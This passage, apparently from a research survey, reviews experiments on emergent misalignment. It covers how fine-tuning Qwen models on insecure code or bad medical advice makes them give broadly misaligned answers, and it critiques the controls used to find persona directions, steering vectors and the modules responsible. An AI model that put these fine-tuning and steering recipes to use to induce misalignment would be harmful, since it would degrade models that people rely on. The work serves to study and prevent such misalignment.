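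Higher rank alone would make the shifts less aligned. If the shifts are random within the adapter's output space, their cosines have a typical magnitude of 1/√r, which is 0.5 at rank 4 and 0.18 at rank 32. A rank-1 adapter on a down-projection always produces cosines of 1 or −1, so it looks like a perfectly consistent steering vector whatever it has learned. Random shifts also have negative cosines as often as positive ones, so their cosines average about zero. A high average at rank 32 must therefore come from something the shifts have in common.

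The prediction applies only if the adapters change only matrices that write directly to the stream. The researchers describe their adapters as acting on whole transformer blocks, and Drake and Eberstadt (2026) note in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that the recipe the researchers were reproducing adapts every linear matrix. An adapter on an up-projection changes neuron activity, and the frozen down-projection can turn that change into a shift in any of the stream's 5,120 dimensions. If the single-layer adapters included such matrices, their rank doesn't set a simple chance level for the shifts.

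How much the adapters learned may explain the result better. The average cosine reflects how much of the shifts' squared length comes from a part that is the same at every token. Rank-32 adapters also generally caused more misalignment, so they may have learned a larger constant shift. Comparing adapters of both ranks at the same training loss would test this.

Consistent shifts didn't always mean misalignment. The shifts at layer 51 looked especially consistent, but the adapter there caused essentially no misalignment, and neither did a steering vector made from its shifts. Vectors from layers 21, 31 and 41 did cause some misalignment, but only after the researchers multiplied them by 150, 35 and 20 respectively. To match the adapters' misalignment, they had to steer so strongly that the answers became less coherent than the adapters' own.

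### A persona direction under LoRA and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B. Over four training seeds, rank-32 adapters made 3.4% of the instruction-tuned model's answers misaligned, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. The researchers also built a persona direction from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers, then measured each model's drift (the change in its average activation on a fixed set of answers) and the cosine between the drift and that direction.

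A drift is a single vector whatever the rank of the update that caused it. The chance level is therefore the same for every row of this table, which covers single training runs of the instruction-tuned model:

| Training | Misaligned answers | Cosine, original answers | Cosine, independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 0.05 | −0.08 |
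| full fine-tuning | 0.1% | −0.10 | −0.21 |

The third column comes from the answers that Drake and Eberstadt used to estimate the direction, and the fourth from answers to other questions. On the first set, adapters move the model towards the persona and full fine-tuning moves it away. On the second, every method moves it away. The methods rank in the same order on both sets, but whether adapters move the model towards the persona or away from it depends on which text the researchers measure.

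Random directions of matched length give cosines near zero, but training on secure code is a better control because it uses the same training procedure. Rank-32 adapters trained on secure code had a cosine of 0.001 on the original answers, so the positive drift seems specific to insecure code. The negative drift of full fine-tuning does not seem specific to insecure code, since it averaged −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code over four seeds.

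Rank may not produce the order either. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a rank-1 adapter caused more misalignment than a rank-64 one. At 0.000003, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and caused no misalignment, while the rank-64 adapter reached 5.1%. Drake and Eberstadt therefore attribute the trend to rank and learning rate together. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) tested ranks from 2 to 512 and reports that misalignment peaked at about 50. In the smaller Qwen models that Drake and Eberstadt tried, misalignment stayed low at every rank.

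They also measured the weights directly, in the attention output and down-projection matrices of five late layers. Their enrichment score is the energy-weighted score divided by its chance level, 1/d, so 1 means chance:

| Update to the instruction-tuned model | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 3.68 | 1.71 |
| full fine-tuning | 1.43 | 1.45 |

Chance scores vary most when each of the ten adapted matrices has only one strong direction. Even then, the standard deviation of the pooled score would be only about 0.45, so uniform chance can't easily explain 3.68. Chance scores for full updates vary far less because these updates spread their energy over many more directions. Against a uniform null model, 1.43 would therefore also be significant, but so would the 1.45 from secure code. Relative to secure code, the enrichment is about 2.2 for LoRA and 1.0 for full fine-tuning.

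Even 2.2 may be too generous. The persona direction came from models that adapters had made misaligned, so whatever those adapters wrote during misaligned answers could become part of the direction. To avoid this circularity, Drake and Eberstadt built a second vector from the original instruction-tuned model by prompting it to behave in evil or ethical ways. They recorded their predictions for this and several other tests before running them:

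| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The independent vector overlaps with the persona direction more than a control does | held, with cosines of only 0.07–0.17 after whitening |
| LoRA on insecure code moves activations towards the vector, and full fine-tuning moves them away | held in the base model; in the instruction-tuned model both moved away |
| LoRA's weight changes are enriched along the vector | failed, with scores of 1.04–1.49 for all updates |
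| Adding the vector causes more misalignment than a random one | held in all six tests |
| Removing it reduces misalignment after training on bad medical advice | failed, 21.0% before and 27.3% after |
| Rank 1 causes more misalignment than rank 64 at every learning rate | failed at the lowest rate |
| LoRA on bad medical advice causes more misalignment than on good advice | held |
| Directions built from harmful training texts cause more misalignment than random ones | failed |

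The third and fourth rows show that greater overlap did not mean a greater effect. The adapters' weights were enriched along the persona direction but hardly along the independent vector. When the researchers added each to the original instruction-tuned model at the same length, the independent vector made 11.5% of answers misaligned and the persona direction none of 800. Choosing a direction by its overlap with the responsible adapters would therefore have selected the one that produced no misaligned answers in this model. The persona direction did have an effect in the base model, where it made 3.55% of answers misaligned, compared with 0.90% for a random direction.

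How much structure misaligned models appear to share depends heavily on the measure. Drake and Eberstadt compared four training sets and found that the directions for financial and sports advice had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after. Insecure code and medical advice had the highest whitened cosine of any two training sets, 0.27, while code directions from different seeds reached 0.75–0.84. They conclude that the persona is a partly shared subspace rather than a single direction.

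Nadaf's higher figures need a similar comparison. He built four-dimensional persona subspaces for four subjects by having the original model read identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Their average overlap was 0.513, 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120. But subspaces for writing style, built the same way, overlapped at 0.801, about 1,025 times chance. A style contrast such as formal versus casual looks much the same in every subject, so subspaces can easily overlap far above chance without any connection to misalignment. Nadaf therefore also measured the overlap between the shared persona and style subspaces. It was 0.182, so most of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace, though the overlap is still over 100 times chance.

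### Directions from activation differences

Finding the directions above requires examples of misaligned answers or prompts that describe the trait. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) instead ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts. They subtracted one model's middle-layer activations from the other's and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five token positions. To interpret a difference, they inserted it into a prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. As baselines, they put each model's average activation through the same procedure.

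They also gave the results to an AI agent that had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the general aim for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with them. An agent without the activation differences identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The activation difference evidently contains information about the subject of the training data, so a module could overlap strongly with it by adding information about finance to the activations. Minder and colleagues attribute these traces of the subject to overfitting, since a model whose training texts all share a theme can reduce its loss by adding the same bias to its activations on every text. In models trained on false facts, adding one ordinary text for every ten training texts weakened the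 traces significantly.

A constant bias also complicates comparisons between prompt sets. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts on training prompts and those on evaluation prompts. Their controls were random vectors and ordinary activations from the evaluation prompts. If fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector whatever the prompt, any two prompt sets will show similar shifts, so a third, unrelated prompt set would be a useful additional control.

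Minder and colleagues tested whether the bias has an effect by replacing the fine-tuned model's component along the bias with the original model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested. On ordinary text it lowered the loss in two of them, which fits the overfitting explanation. For comparison, they made the same replacement along the difference between two random activations from the original model. They didn't use random vectors because these may lie mostly in directions that don't affect later layers.

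These controls use realistic directions but don't match the size of the change. By construction, the two models differ a lot along the bias. They probably differ much less along a random activation difference, so replacing the component along that difference would hardly alter the activation. A control that moved the activation equally far along another direction would separate the two explanations.

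### Ablation, steering and their controls

Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but it doesn't show that a particular module uses it. Ablating a direction from the residual stream has a related problem, because it removes every module's contribution at once. In the bad-medical model, Drake and Eberstadt cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8% by projecting out the model's own persona direction in a few layers, while projecting out a random direction left the rate near 22%. This is good evidence that the model uses the persona direction, but it doesn't show which weights put it there.

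Nadaf's experiments illustrate the gap between finding a direction linked to a behaviour and finding the weights that cause it. Projecting the persona subspace out of the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but applying the same projection to the weights' gradients had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). One explanation is that weights can cause misalignment without writing along the subspace, if later layers convert their output into it. Optimizers such as Adam could also reintroduce the removed component, because they rescale each weight's gradient separately. Editing the subspace out of the weights after training also failed. In the most precise edit, about 97% of the activity along the subspace formed again.

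The control for the successful projection was to project out a random subspace of the same rank, which had no effect. But a random subspace that small holds well under 1% of a typical activation's squared length, whereas a subspace built from real activations can hold far more. The successful projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have interfered with learning in general. Projecting out the style subspace would be a stricter control, since that subspace has the same rank and comes from the same procedure.

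Matching the length of a random vector solves only part of this problem, because equally long vectors can have very different effects. In Quemy's experiments on GPT-2's last layer, perturbations along influential directions changed the output about ten times as much as perturbations along random ones. A norm-matched random vector therefore shows that the effect isn't due to length alone, but to show that the effect is specific to misalignment, researchers need another direction that affects the output just as strongly.

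Random controls can have effects of their own. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona direction from its activations, then tested it without the steering. Misaligned answers rose from 19.2% to 28.4%, averaged over three seeds. They suggest that the optimizer compensates for the subtraction by moving the model further towards the persona. Subtracting a random direction of the same length lowered misaligned answers to 12.0%. On insecure code, projecting the persona direction out during LoRA training reduced misalignment in all three seeds. The effect of removing a direction depends on the training data and on how researchers remove it.

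Replacing a module's output tests whether the module causes a behaviour more directly than measuring overlap does. Haseeb and Tahir did this for attention heads. The score they used to select heads includes the response of the layers between a head and the layer where they measured the direction. The five selected heads together produced 22% of the full movement in the medical model, 48% in the finance model and 52% in the sports model. Restoring those heads' original outputs cut misaligned answers by 41%, 75% and 73% respectively. The movement and the reduction in misaligned answers roughly agree, but three models are too few to establish a correlation.

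Each selected set reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets from the same layers. With only ten random sets, the p-value for any one model can't fall below 1/11, or 0.09, but the intervals Haseeb and Tahir got by resampling prompts exclude zero. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three models. Replacing their outputs in one model with those from another restored 59–119% of their original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. Any fine-tuning might still change these heads, and ranking the heads of a harmlessly fine-tuned model against the same direction would test this. Haseeb and Tahir did replace the five medical heads in a model trained on good medical advice, and the preference barely changed.

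When several modules have the same rank, their activity can also help distinguish their roles. Each of the nine rank-1 adapters in Soligo and Turner's smaller fine-tune multiplies its B by a single number at every token. The team trained classifiers on these nine numbers. Two adapters were especially useful for separating medical from non-medical misaligned answers, while six others helped separate misaligned from aligned answers on other subjects. The classifiers were weak (the best average accuracy was 69%), so the team also steered the model with subsets of the adapters. The results supported a division between adapters for bad medical advice and adapters for general misalignment. Neither rank nor the cosine with a single misalignment direction would have predicted this division.
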